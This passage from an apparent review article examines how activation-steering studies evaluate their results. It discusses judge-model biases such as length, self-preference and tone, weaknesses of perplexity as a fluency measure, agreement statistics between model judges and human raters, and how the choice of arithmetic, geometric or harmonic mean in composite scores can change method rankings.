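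Padding an answer is a better test of length bias than a correlation, because it changes the length without improving the content. Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad the worse answer in each pair. Qwen3-4B's consistency as a judge was 73.9 per cent without reasoning and 83.5 per cent with it, its lowest result on any of the biases they tested.

Length bias could favour damaged text in a pairwise comparison. A strongly steered model may repeat itself until it reaches the token limit, while the unsteered model finishes its answer and stops. A short limit such as AxBench's 128 tokens reduces the difference in length because it cuts off most answers at about the same point.

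Length is harder to correct for statistically than position. The same answer can appear first in one comparison and second in another, so a Bradley–Terry model can separate the answer's quality from the effect of its position. But an answer has the same length in every comparison, so if it keeps winning, the model cannot separate the effect of its content from the effect of its length. Researchers can test whether the judge prefers longer answers by padding some of them and comparing each padded version with its original.

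### The judge's own family

Judges tend to favour text that they wrote themselves. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) suggests this may be because judges prefer text they find predictable, and they find their own text the most predictable. This bias could distort ratings as well as comparisons, because a judge can favour predictable text even when it sees only one answer.

Self-preference bias should largely cancel when both answers come from the same model. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* relies on this. GPT-5.1 judges pairs of its own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rescores a small sample as a check. Most steering studies also compare steered and unsteered answers from one model. However, steering makes a model's text less typical, so if the bias comes from predictability, a judge from the same family might still favour the unsteered answer. A judge from another developer is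 safer.

A related problem arises when the same model, or a close relative, writes the training examples and judges the results. The vector then reflects that model's idea of a concept, and the judge rates the text against the same idea. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau et al., 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write examples of concepts such as icy water, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge the steered text. For temperatures, it also used a program that searches the text for the target number, which needs no judge. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) avoided the problem by using a Mistral model to write the examples and an OLMo model to judge.

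Training and scoring a method on the same benchmark can create the same overlap. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trained a steering method on AxBench's examples of preferred and rejected answers, then scored it with AxBench's own procedure. The method beat a plain instruction by about 25 per cent on concepts left out of the training, averaged over six models. On two outside benchmarks, it beat the reference method by about 6 per cent at steering the language of an answer and did no better at steering personality. The larger gain on AxBench may partly reflect the shared examples and scoring, but the personality benchmark left almost no room for improvement because the reference scores were already at least 4.92 out of 5.

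### Answers cut off by a token limit

A judge may mark an answer as disfluent because it stops mid-sentence, even though the researchers' token limit cut it off. This harms absolute fluency ratings most, because in a comparison both answers are usually cut off.

AxBench's prompts call the text a fragment, which reduces the risk that a judge will penalize it for being cut off. Cowley and colleagues rewrote the rubrics to treat the text as a full response, so they had to add a warning that a fixed token budget may have cut the response short and that a response ending mid-sentence can still earn the top fluency score. They do not report scores for the same texts without the warning, so the size of the effect is unknown.

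Their rubric can still give a good answer an overall score of zero if a token limit cuts it off in the middle of a word. They treat a response that ends mid-word as a sign of real failure and give it 0 for fluency, and the overall score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

A simple solution is to delete everything after the last complete sentence from both steered and unsteered answers before judging. An answer with no complete sentence should go to the judge unchanged, because it may be stuck in a loop. A short token limit might also hide text that breaks down later, but Macocco and colleagues found that extending their outputs from 100 to 300 tokens made little difference to the comparisons between methods.

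### Perplexity and type–token ratio

Many steering researchers check fluency with perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Lower values are supposed to mean more fluent text.

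Repetitive text can have low perplexity without being fluent, because after a few rounds of the same phrase the next word is almost certain. Macocco and colleagues tested eight models under six conditions: three steering methods, a plain instruction, extra training and no intervention. They used one OLMo model to calculate perplexity and a larger one to rate fluency from 0 to 2. Across the 48 combinations, the correlation between average perplexity and average fluency was 0.

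The type–token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) correlated with fluency at 0.81. Four of the paper's example texts show why. The perplexities come from the paper, and the ratios come from a simple word count that ignores capitalization.

| Text | Perplexity | Type–token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.3 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots | 5.2 | 0.58 |
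| A sentence about London's population | 14.4 | 1.00 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 0.86 |

The broken text has the best perplexity and the grammatical question has the worst. The type–token ratio picks out the broken text easily.

The correlation of 0.81 probably overstates how useful the type–token ratio is. The judge's fluency prompt gives repetition as an example of text that deserves a 0, so a measure of repetition was bound to correlate with the judge's scores. The correlation is also between averages for whole methods, not scores for single answers. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough to detect subtler damage from future methods.

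The type–token ratio also can't detect incoherent text made of varied words. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) studied not steered models but diffusion language models, which write many tokens in parallel. They built a program that outputs the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web text, over and over. Its output had a perplexity of 19.6, better than the 20.7 of a trained diffusion model, and scored higher for word variety than human text. The first 400 tokens are all different, so a short sample would also have an almost perfect type–token ratio.

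The ratio of distinct words to total words is still useful as a quick check for repetition. Researchers should compare texts of the same length, because longer texts reuse common words and so have lower ratios.

### Mentioning a word and expressing a concept

Simple checks for the concept can also give repetitive text high scores. Macocco and colleagues used a small model to represent the meaning of each text and the name of its concept as lists of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. The repeated carrot phrase scored 0.60, the two real sentences about carrots scored 0.54, and the odd question about the sound of a carrot scored 0.70. Averaged over many texts, this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with the judge's concept scores, so it can rank methods, but some of the same repetition may also have raised the judge's scores. Similarly, Cowley and colleagues' search for the target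 number finds it whether or not the sentence makes sense.

A model judge can do better if its instructions specify what does not count. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find the sparse-autoencoder feature that best represents a concept. Its steered text is scored using two lists for each concept, one of strong evidence and one of insufficient evidence. For cats, strong evidence includes an explicit mention of a cat, or several specific signs such as purring and whiskers. Words like "owner", "elegant" or "fur" are not enough on their own. For French, most of the answer must be grammatical French, and a mention of France doesn't count.

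These lists exclude loosely related words better than they exclude repetition. An answer that repeats "cat" forty times still mentions a cat explicitly, so the judge needs a separate rating for broken text. Pairwise comparison is probably more vulnerable to repetition than absolute rating, because a judge asked which answer has more of the concept may pick the one with more mentions.

### Whether comparison amplifies bias

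Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence against pairwise comparison in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, a study of unsteered answers. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred. Then they had a model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing the facts, and asked the judge again. The rewritten answer won in about 35 per cent of comparisons. When the same judges rated the answers separately from 1 to 7, the preference reversed in only 9 per cent of cases.

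This matters for steering because steering vectors often change tone. If researchers steer a model towards flattery and then ask a judge which answer follows the instruction better, the judge may prefer the steered answer for its flattery even when it is no more useful.

Defenders of comparison can reply that ratings are stable partly because they are insensitive. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never reverse a preference. Ratings do miss real differences, many of which Landesberg's GPT-5 could detect by comparing the answers. The MT-Bench experiment also has no correct answers, so Tripathi and colleagues measured how often verdicts changed, not how often they were wrong. A reader might reasonably prefer a more confident answer.

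Their second experiment is more convincing. It used 400 requests with formatting rules that a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs. Both answers in a pair followed all the rules, and the judges were told to consider nothing else, so every pair should have tied. When rating answers, the judges gave both the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of pairs. When comparing them, the judges could call a tie but did so in only 2 to 7 per cent of pairs, and they tended to favour the answer with the more assertive, elaborate or flattering style.

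The researchers then took an answer that broke at least one of the three rules and made it sound more assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two rules, while ratings stayed about as accurate as before. The ratings could still be used to detect broken rules, so they were not just insensitive.

All four judges came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and none reasoned before answering. Tone may bias stronger judges less. It is sensible to use ratings for rules that an answer either follows or breaks, and to reserve comparisons for differences of degree. A researcher can first check a judge by giving it pairs that differ only in tone and allowing ties.

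### A blinded test with a random direction

Tan and colleagues' benchmark combines several of these protections in one test:

1. Gemma-2-9B answers 20 instructions in three ways: unsteered, steered with the chosen feature, and steered with a random vector of the same length at the same strength.
2. A program labels the three answers A, B and C in shuffled order, so the judge doesn't know which is which.
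3. GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 4 for the concept and for how well it does the task, and separately flags broken text.
4. The program shuffles the answers again for a second round of ratings and averages the two.

Each control tests a different explanation for a high concept rating.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Unsteered answer | The model would have expressed the concept anyway |
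| Random vector | Any push of that size would have raised the rating |
| Hidden labels | The judge expected to find the concept in the steered answer |
| Shuffled order | The steered answer gained from always having the same position |

If T is the average concept rating, the steering score is

100 × max(0, (T_steered − max(T_unsteered, T_random)) / 4)

Suppose the steered answers average 3.0, the unsteered ones 0.2 and those steered with a random vector 0.5. The score is 100 × (3.0 − 0.5) / 4, or 62.5. Without the random vector, it would be 70. In the benchmark, features chosen by experts scored 57.8 on average, while the best AI agent's choices scored 31.5.

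Hiding the labels prevents the judge from relying on them, but the judge can often still guess from the text which answer is steered. For example, when a model is steered toward cats, only the steered answer may mention them throughout.

The random vector is also an imperfect control because it may damage the text less than the real vector, even though both have the same length. If so, the comparison can't show whether the judge mistakes damage for the concept. Researchers could increase the random vector's strength until both sets of answers are equally coherent. They could also use several random vectors, since Tan and colleagues used only one for each feature and one unusual vector could shift the score. Vectors built from shuffled examples, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues used, would add another check.

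Showing the judge all three answers together may also affect the ratings, because a passing mention of a cat stands out more beside two answers that don't mention one. Rating each answer in a separate call, as AxBench does, would avoid both this contrast effect and position bias, and researchers could still keep the unsteered and random controls.

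## How closely model judges match human readers

Hidden labels and random controls remove some of a model judge's biases, but testing whether its scores match what readers perceive requires people to read the same text. Several steering studies since 2025 have compared their model ratings with human judgments, and most report good agreement. The strength of this evidence depends on which outputs people read, how many people read each one, and which statistic the researchers chose.

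People also disagree with one another, so even an ideal judge would not match any one of them perfectly. Wu and colleagues had five people rate 30 AxBench outputs each. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

The 0.57 also limits how closely any judge can match one person's ratings. Suppose each person's rating is the average view of a very large group plus some personal noise. A judge that gave the group's view would have a correlation of √0.57, or about 0.75, with one person's ratings. AxBench's judge reached roughly three quarters of that limit, which leaves room for a better one. The sample is small, though. If all five people read the same 30 outputs, the 95 per cent interval around 0.58 runs from about 0.28 to 0.78.

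### What kappa depends on

Macocco and colleagues ran a much larger check. They drew 1,200 outputs at random from all their models and methods, not only the steered ones, and divided them among themselves. One author rated each output from 0 to 2, using the judge's instructions and without knowing where the output came from. They measured agreement with linearly weighted kappa, which takes into account how far apart two scores are:

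kappa = 1 − (average distance observed) / (average distance expected by chance)

The distance expected by chance is what would remain after randomly shuffling each rater's scores among the outputs. Their paper gives the counts and kappas in this table, from which the two distances can be calculated.

| Attribute | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart | Average distance | Expected by chance | Kappa |
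|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 992 | 141 | 55 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.779 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.620 |
| Instruction following | 817 | 326 | 45 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.456 |

The judge matched the authors' scores slightly more often on fluency than on concept, and differed from them by two points far less often. Yet its kappa is lower for fluency, because kappa discounts agreement expected by chance. Most fluency scores were alike, so two raters who ignored the text would still have given similar scores. Concept scores were mostly 0 or 2, which made chance agreement much less likely. The judge's kappa for concept would probably have been lower if the researchers had tested it only on successfully steered outputs.

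Simple percentage agreement, by contrast, can overstate how closely a judge matches human readers when most texts get the same rating. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), which studies unsteered summaries, the experts' median fluency rating was 5 out of 5 for 86 per cent of the texts, so a judge that gave every summary a 5 would agree with the experts 86 per cent of the time. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), model judges labelling unsteered text agreed often on one category, but kappa was low because nearly all the labels were the same.

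The low kappa for instruction following comes mainly from 176 cases in which the author gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. In most of these, the model answered a request such as "Explain a belief" by defining the word "belief". The judge counted this as directly related to the request, but the authors considered it a poor answer, presumably because they expected an explanation of a particular belief. Counting the 176 cases as agreements would raise the number of matching scores from 817 to 993, one more than for concept.

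Macocco and colleagues conclude that agreement on instruction following is close to the rest once this mismatch is taken into account. Their explanation of the cause is fair, but any judge would look better if its largest group of disagreements were excused. The judge's ratings are also reasonable under the rubric, which is about how strongly the answer relates to the request, since a definition of belief is clearly related to a request about beliefs. They seem to have rated whether the model did what the user wanted, which most people would call following an instruction. The fault may therefore lie in the rubric, in which case a better judge would not fix it.

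The authors all rated 30 further outputs and agreed well with one another (average kappa 0.82). But they had chosen the rubric and knew what it was for, so outsiders would probably agree less.

### Right order, wrong level

A judge can put outputs in nearly the right order and still be wrong about how much of an attribute they contain. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Developers often test AI agents on simulated users, but a language model playing a user tends to write like a helpful assistant. The researchers steered Qwen 3.5 9B to write more like a real user, and GPT 5 Mini rated its requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and information pacing. A request scores high on pacing if it gives only the immediate need and leaves the details for later.

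To check the judge, 30 people rated 200 of these requests, 50 at each of four steering strengths, with six people rating each request. As strength rose from 0 to 0.3, the average human score went from 2.23 to 3.77 and the judge's from 1.63 to 3.39. The judge's average was lower at every strength but rose by a similar amount, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the average of the six people's scores.

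The separate attributes look much less tidy.

| Attribute | People, strength 0 to 0.3 | Judge, strength 0 to 0.3 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 2.29 to 4.15 | 1.80 to 4.18 | 0.80 |
| Informality | 2.18 to 3.32 | 1.02 to 1.50 | 0.44 |
| Information pacing | 2.23 to 3.83 | 2.08 to 4.50 | 0.75 |

The judge overstated the gains in brevity and pacing, and its ratings showed less than half of the gain in informality. These errors largely cancelled out in the overall score. People rated the most strongly steered requests as slightly casual, while the judge rated them as still formal.

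The correlation on informality is weak partly because the six people disagreed about which requests were more casual. Their Kendall's W, a measure of how similarly several raters rank the same items, was 0.432. For six raters, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.32 between any two of them. A seventh person's ratings would then have had a correlation of about 0.48 with the average of the six. The judge's correlation was 0.44, so it ranked informality about as well as another person would have.

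Disagreement among the human raters cannot explain the gap of nearly two points in average score, however, because individual leanings mostly average out over 30 people. The judge's own average may also be unstable. At the same layer and strength, it gave an average informality score of 3.66 in the main experiment of Jeong and colleagues but 1.50 in the human check.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) shows a similar gap for models steered to explain concepts by comparing them with something familiar, such as a TCP/IP handshake with knocking on a door. Fifteen people rated the quality of the analogy from 1 to 5 for 30 concepts, each explained plainly, with steering, and after a written instruction to use an analogy. The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, ranked the three conditions in the same order as the people did, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.663 with theirs (95 per cent interval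 0.534 to 0.763).

The table sets the human averages beside the judge's averages for the same three models on the study's full test of 300 concepts.

| Explanation | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.32 | 2.73 |
| Steered | 3.16 | 3.34 |
| Written instruction | 3.80 | 4.07 |

The rubric gives a 1 to an explanation with no analogy, so people's score of 1.32 for plain explanations looks about right. The judge scored plain explanations 2.73, so it gave considerable credit for analogies to explanations that mostly had none. The comparison is rough because the people and the judge rated explanations of different sets of concepts, but that difference is unlikely to account for a gap of 1.4 points.

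The error makes steering look much weaker than it was. Steering raised people's ratings by 1.84 points and the judge's by 0.61. Dividing each gain by the gain from the written instruction narrows the gap but doesn't close it, giving 74 per cent for people and 46 per cent for the judge. This correction assumes that the judge compresses the whole scale evenly, but this judge compressed the bottom more than the top.

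A rank correlation uses only the order of scores, so it cannot detect whether a model judge scores consistently higher or lower than human readers. Krippendorff's alpha compares the scores themselves and penalises such a difference. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, the judge Gemma 3 had a modest rank correlation of 0.251 with the experts on fluency, but an alpha of −0.379 once its scores were rounded to whole numbers. A negative alpha means that the scores disagreed more than expected by chance.

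A constant offset does little harm. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of unsteered multilingual text, reports that its judges scored 0.21 points lower than people on average, and notes that this does not affect rankings when the same judges score every model. The offsets on informality and analogies are worse because they change with the text, so a researcher who subtracts the unsteered score still gets the size of the effect wrong.

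### Where emotion scores part from human perception

The largest of these human studies is *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, with 190 participants and more than 7,000 ratings. The researchers steered a version of Llama 3 towards six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each participant read the 48 texts for one of 19 prompts, with ten participants per prompt, and rated every text from 0 to 7 for all six emotions and for comprehensibility. The participants had first passed a short test of recognising emotions in writing, so they may be more perceptive than ordinary readers.

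The emotion scores came from DistilRoBERTa, a small classifier that estimates the probability of each emotion. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about judges such as GPT-4o-mini, which follow a written rubric. For each emotion, the researchers correlated the average human rating at each steering strength with the average classifier score. The correlation was above 0.97 for disgust, fear and sadness, 0.813 for joy, 0.758 for anger and 0.157 for surprise. The abstract presents the mean, 0.776, as agreement on quality, but these correlations concern emotion.

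Each of these correlations is computed from only eight points. Averaging over all prompts and participants removes most disagreement about individual texts, and any two measures that rise steadily with strength will correlate highly, so the levels of the measures are more informative than their correlation.

| Target emotion | People at strength 0 (0–7) | People at 0.35 (0–7) | Classifier at 0.35 (0–1) |
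|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | About 0.6 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | About 0.2 |

The classifier was close to its maximum for disgust and fear while the average human rating was still below 5 out of 7. The researchers suggest that people avoid the top of a scale, which may be part of the reason. The two scores also measure different things, since the classifier estimates how likely an emotion is and people rated how intense it was. A text can express mild disgust unmistakably, and the classifier would then be right to give it a score near 1.

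For joy, people's ratings peaked at 4.63 at strength 0.30 and fell to 3.83 at 0.35, where the classifier's score was still near its maximum. Someone choosing a strength from the classifier's score alone could easily have picked 0.35, which readers found less joyful.

As steering toward anger increased, people noticed more anger, disgust and sadness in the text. The classifier gave anger low scores and mainly raised its score for disgust, from 0.2 to just above 0.5. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so it cannot give two emotions high scores at once. Participants rated each emotion separately, which avoids this restriction.

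The same study shows how much the reported reliability depends on the number of readers. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between texts. It was between 0.24 and 0.43 for a single participant on five of the emotions, and between 0.71 and 0.87 for the average of ten participants, which is the range given in the abstract. The ten-person average was dependable, but a study with one reader per text would have compared its model judge with much noisier human scores.

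For surprise, the intraclass correlation was only 0.28 even with ten people. Their average rating changed very little across the strengths, from 1.47 to 1.18, so there was hardly any real difference to agree about, and the low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the participants were careless. The intraclass correlation also measures only agreement among people, so it can be high even if the model judge disagrees with all of them.

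### Fluency scores near the ceiling

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, 23 people rated 296 outputs from four steering methods and the unsteered model on AxBench's three attributes. People and the model judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, ranked all five in the same order, and both gave the best method an average overall score of 1.01 out of 2. They agreed much less on individual outputs.

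| Attribute | Rank correlation, judge and people | Two people gave the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.548 | 54.8% |
| Instruction following | 0.548 | 67.4% |
| Fluency | 0.194 | 71.1% |

People gave the top fluency score to 228 of the 296 outputs, while the judge gave a score of 1 to 175 of them. On average, people scored fluency 0.33 points higher than the judge did. The researchers attribute the low correlation to the judge's stricter scoring and the clustering of human scores at the top, rather than to disagreement about which outputs were better.

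Strictness explains only part of the low correlation between the judge and the people. With these score totals, a lenient rater and a strict one who ranked the outputs identically could still reach a correlation of about 0.5. The judge and the people must also have disagreed about which outputs were less fluent.

The human scores may be as much to blame as the judge's. Each of 202 outputs had only one rater. On the 94 outputs with two or more raters, people gave the same fluency score 71.1 per cent of the time. If 77 per cent of the scores on these outputs were also 2s, two people scoring at random in those proportions would match between 62 and 65 per cent of the time. The researchers report 0.780 on Gwet's AC2, a statistic designed to be less sensitive to lopsided scores. That is a legitimate choice, but the figure alone does not show how little the raters improved on chance.

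The human raters and the judge also worked from slightly different instructions. AxBench's top concept score requires "natural" integration, and the researchers found that people marked down concepts that seemed out of place in the answer. Steering is supposed to put concepts where they would not normally appear, so the researchers told raters that "natural" referred only to how the concept fitted into the sentences. Raters were also told to ignore formatting such as bullet points. The judge's prompt included neither clarification, so some of the disagreement may come from the difference in instructions.

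All raters first had to pass two test items. One repeated the same sentence three times, and raters had to give it 0 for fluency. This screens out careless raters, but it also removes anyone who thinks a grammatical sentence deserves a 1 however often it appears.

### Checking the judge only on easy pairs

Some persona-vector studies validate the judge with an easier test. People see two answers that the judge scored far apart on a trait and choose the one that shows more of it. If they nearly always agree with the judge, the judge is at least scoring the right trait. But the test does not show whether the judge can detect a small difference between two answers.

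A simple model gives an idea of how large the gap could be. Suppose that the judge's scores and people's average scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r between them. If the judge's scores for two answers are d standard deviations apart, the chance that people put the answers in the same order is

Φ(r·d / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ again gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point.

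| Correlation between judge and people | Scores 3 standard deviations apart | 1 apart | 0.25 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% | 59% | 52% |
| 0.6 | 94% | 70% | 55% |
| 0.9 | Over 99% | 93% | 64% |

A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings would get 94 per cent of pairs right when the two answers' ratings are far apart, but would do barely better than chance when they are only a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Answers from neighbouring steering strengths are likely to be that close.

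Choosing pairs by the judge's own scores also excludes any two answers that the judge scored equally, even if people would find one of them much more evil. The test can therefore reveal score differences that don't match any difference people see, but it can't reveal differences that the scores miss.

Jeong and colleagues avoided this in a second check by choosing pairs according to who wrote them. They took 998 messages from real users and had GPT 5 reconstruct each one from the earlier conversation. The judge scored the real message as more like a user's in 63.2 per cent of pairs, the reconstruction in 11.8 per cent, and both the same in 24.9 per cent. Judges usually do much better on wide pairs, but this result is more informative because the judge had no part in choosing the pairs. The check still does not test whether the judge can tell two steering strengths apart.

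Agreement on easy pairs is enough for some purposes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report high agreement between their judge and people. Where their scores for evil split into two extremes, the judge mostly needs to tell the two groups apart. Fluency under moderate steering is harder to judge because many outputs fall between clean and broken.

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steered diffusion language models and compared their judge's fluency ratings with human ones. Two of the authors rated 100 outputs from 1 to 5, and the judge matched the human consensus 73 per cent of the time. Agreement was at least 78 per cent at the ends of the scale but only 55 per cent for outputs with a score of 3.

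Zhou and colleagues argue that the judge's lower reliability in the middle of the fluency scale matters little, because they use the score mainly to reject badly damaged text. Their rule excludes any setting whose average fluency is less than half that of the unsteered model. For the model LLaDA, the limit is about 1.8, near the bottom of the scale, where the judge is more reliable. But they also use fluency to compare methods. When they steered LLaDA towards one attribute at a time, steering with constant strength averaged 2.56 and their own method averaged 2.97. This comparison depends more on the middle of the scale than the rejection rule does, although averaging over many outputs reduces random error and an average near 3 can come from a mixture of good and bad texts.

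A harder test would take pairs from neighbouring steering strengths, include some that the judge scored equally, and have several people read each pair. These readers could also rate the answers separately, which would let researchers check the level of the judge's scores as well as their order. The main obstacle is the amount of human reading required. Twenty pairs from widely separated strengths are enough to expose a judge that is scoring the wrong thing, but measuring agreement on close pairs to within five percentage points takes nearly 400.

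## Combining competing attributes into one score

Steering a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge while it writes a recipe usually makes the recipe mention the bridge more, but also makes it a worse recipe. Even if every judge agreed on every score, someone would still have to decide how much worse is acceptable. Many steering studies settle this with a formula that combines the concept, instruction and fluency scores into one composite score. Researchers then use the composite score to rank methods and choose the steering strength, so a different formula can change both the ranking and the strength they choose.

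### Three kinds of average

Let C, I and F be one answer's scores for concept, instruction following and fluency, each from 0 to 2. The arithmetic mean is (C + I + F) / 3. The geometric mean is the cube root of C × I × F. The harmonic mean, which Wu and colleagues chose for AxBench, is

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and counts as 0 if any of the three scores is 0. The five invented sourdough answers get these results:

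| Answer | C, I, F | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, ordinary recipe | 0, 2, 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| R1, one stray remark | 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| R2, recipe told through the bridge | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| R3, rambling piece | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| R4, "Golden Gate" over and over | 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Under the arithmetic mean, R0 ties with R3, although steering had no effect on R0. A model that gave fluent, relevant answers but was unaffected by steering would score 1.33 out of 2 under the arithmetic mean and close to 0 under the harmonic mean. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, three unsteered models had harmonic scores between 0.15 and 0.17, presumably because a few of their answers happened to contain the concept.

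*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) includes two scored answers that show how the choice of mean matters. Asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China wrote a guide to Beijing, which scored 2 for concept, 0 for instruction following and 1 for fluency. A model steered towards posters wrote a review of a symphony concert that kept bringing up posters, and it scored 1 on all three. Both answers have an arithmetic mean of 1, but the harmonic mean is 0 for the Beijing guide and 1 for the concert review. The harmonic mean better reflects how useless the guide is to someone visiting Alabama.

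The harmonic mean is also very sensitive to a judge's mistakes on scores near zero. Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model towards ornithology and asked for the history of Walt Disney. The model described him as a mousey-looking bird who grew up alongside finches and sparrows. The judge gave the answer a 0 for concept, so the overall score was 0. Correcting the concept score to 1 would raise the harmonic mean from 0 to 1.0, but the arithmetic mean only from 0.67 to 1.0.

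The geometric mean has the advantage that the ranking doesn't depend on the scale used for each attribute. For example, converting fluency scores from a 0–2 scale to a 0–100 scale by multiplying them by 50 multiplies every geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. With the arithmetic mean, the converted fluency scores would dominate the other two attributes, while with the harmonic mean they would hardly count, because their reciprocals would be tiny.

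All three averages give R1 and R2 the same score, as would any formula that treats the attributes alike, because the two answers have the same three numbers in a different order. An evaluator can break the tie only by deciding whether a point of concept is worth more than a point of fluency.

### Averaging answers or attributes first

Suppose a method produces R0 for one request and R4 for the next. If a researcher takes the harmonic mean of each answer's scores and then averages the two means, the result is 0, because each answer scores 0 on at least one attribute. If the researcher averages each attribute across the answers first, concept comes to (0 + 2) / 2 = 1, and so do instruction following and fluency. The harmonic mean of 1, 1 and 1 is 1, so the method appears to write passable steered text even though neither answer was passable.

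Averaging each attribute across answers before combining the attributes never gives a lower harmonic or geometric score than combining them for each answer and then averaging. It raises the score most when different answers fail on different attributes. The arithmetic mean is the same in either order.

Yang and colleagues state that they combine the scores answer by answer, which is safer than combining overall percentages. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* multiplies the overall percentage of truthful answers by the overall percentage of informative ones on one of its tests, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Multiplying is sensible because a model that declined every question would be fully truthful but uninformative, and would score zero. But a model that declined half the questions and confidently answered the other half wrongly would be 50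 per cent truthful and 50 per cent informative. It would score 25 out of 100 even though none of its answers was both truthful and informative.

### The numbers on the scale

A composite score treats 0, 1 and 2 as quantities, but the rubric only defines their order. Suppose method A gives one answer that scores 1 on all three attributes and one that scores 2 on all three. Method B gives two answers that each score 1, 2 and 2. Both methods have an average harmonic mean of 1.5. The table shows what happens to these averages when the researcher assigns different numbers to the three levels and the judge's judgements stay the same.

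| Numbers for the three levels | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 0, 1.5, 2 | 1.75 | 1.80 |

Scoring the top level as 3 instead of 2 favours the method with one excellent answer, and scoring the middle level as 1.5 instead of 1 favours the method whose answers are both fairly good. Nothing in the rubric makes 0, 1, 2 more correct than either alternative.

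B has the higher arithmetic mean in all three rows, but rankings by arithmetic mean can also change with the numbers assigned to the rating levels. An answer with scores of 0, 2 and 2 ties with one that has 1, 1 and 2. If the levels are renumbered from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 3, the first answer has the higher mean. If they are renumbered to 0, 1.5 and 2, the second does.

Without any new judge calls, a researcher can recalculate the composites with two or three sets of numbers for the levels and see whether the ranking of methods changes. If each answer has several ratings, a graded response model can estimate how far apart the levels are. Counts are safer still, because the share of answers with a concept score of 2 and no score below 1 stays the same whatever numbers are assigned to the levels.

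### Minimum scores

Setting a minimum avoids having to trade attributes against each other. A company might decide not to show users anything below a certain quality, and then choose the remaining output that expresses the concept most strongly. If every answer must score 2 for instruction following and at least 1 for fluency, the best sourdough answer is R2, or R1 if fluency must also be 2.

For personality traits and emotions, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports the strongest effect each method achieved while fluency and relevance to the prompt both stayed above 85 per cent. The researchers' own method led at this cut-off and at the others they tried. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) is stricter, requiring a method to control the behaviour, preserve the model's other abilities and withstand changes to the input, all at one fixed setting, so a high score on one requirement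 cannot make up for failing another.

With a minimum fluency score of 85, a setting that scores 84 for fluency and 90 for the trait fails, while one that scores 86 and 60 passes, even though few readers would notice the difference in fluency. Measurement error makes this worse, because the strongest setting that passes is often close to the minimum, and some settings pass only because their measured scores happened to be too high. A setting can also average 85 for fluency when 15 in every hundred answers are broken, if the rest are perfect. A company that cares about the worst answers should apply the minimum to each answer and report how many pass.

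Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, reduce the effect of a hard coherence cutoff by comparing methods at the same coherence. They search over steering strengths and estimate the trait score each method would have at a coherence of 80 out of 100, or at the coherence a written instruction achieves. Suppose one strength gives a coherence of 84 and a trait score of 60, and the next gives 76 and 72. A coherence of 80 is halfway between them, so the estimated trait score is 66. This is fairer than comparing a method at 81 with another at 95 because both passed the cutoff. However, it assumes that the scores change smoothly between the two strengths, which is doubtful near the point where the text becomes incoherent.

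### Trade-off curves

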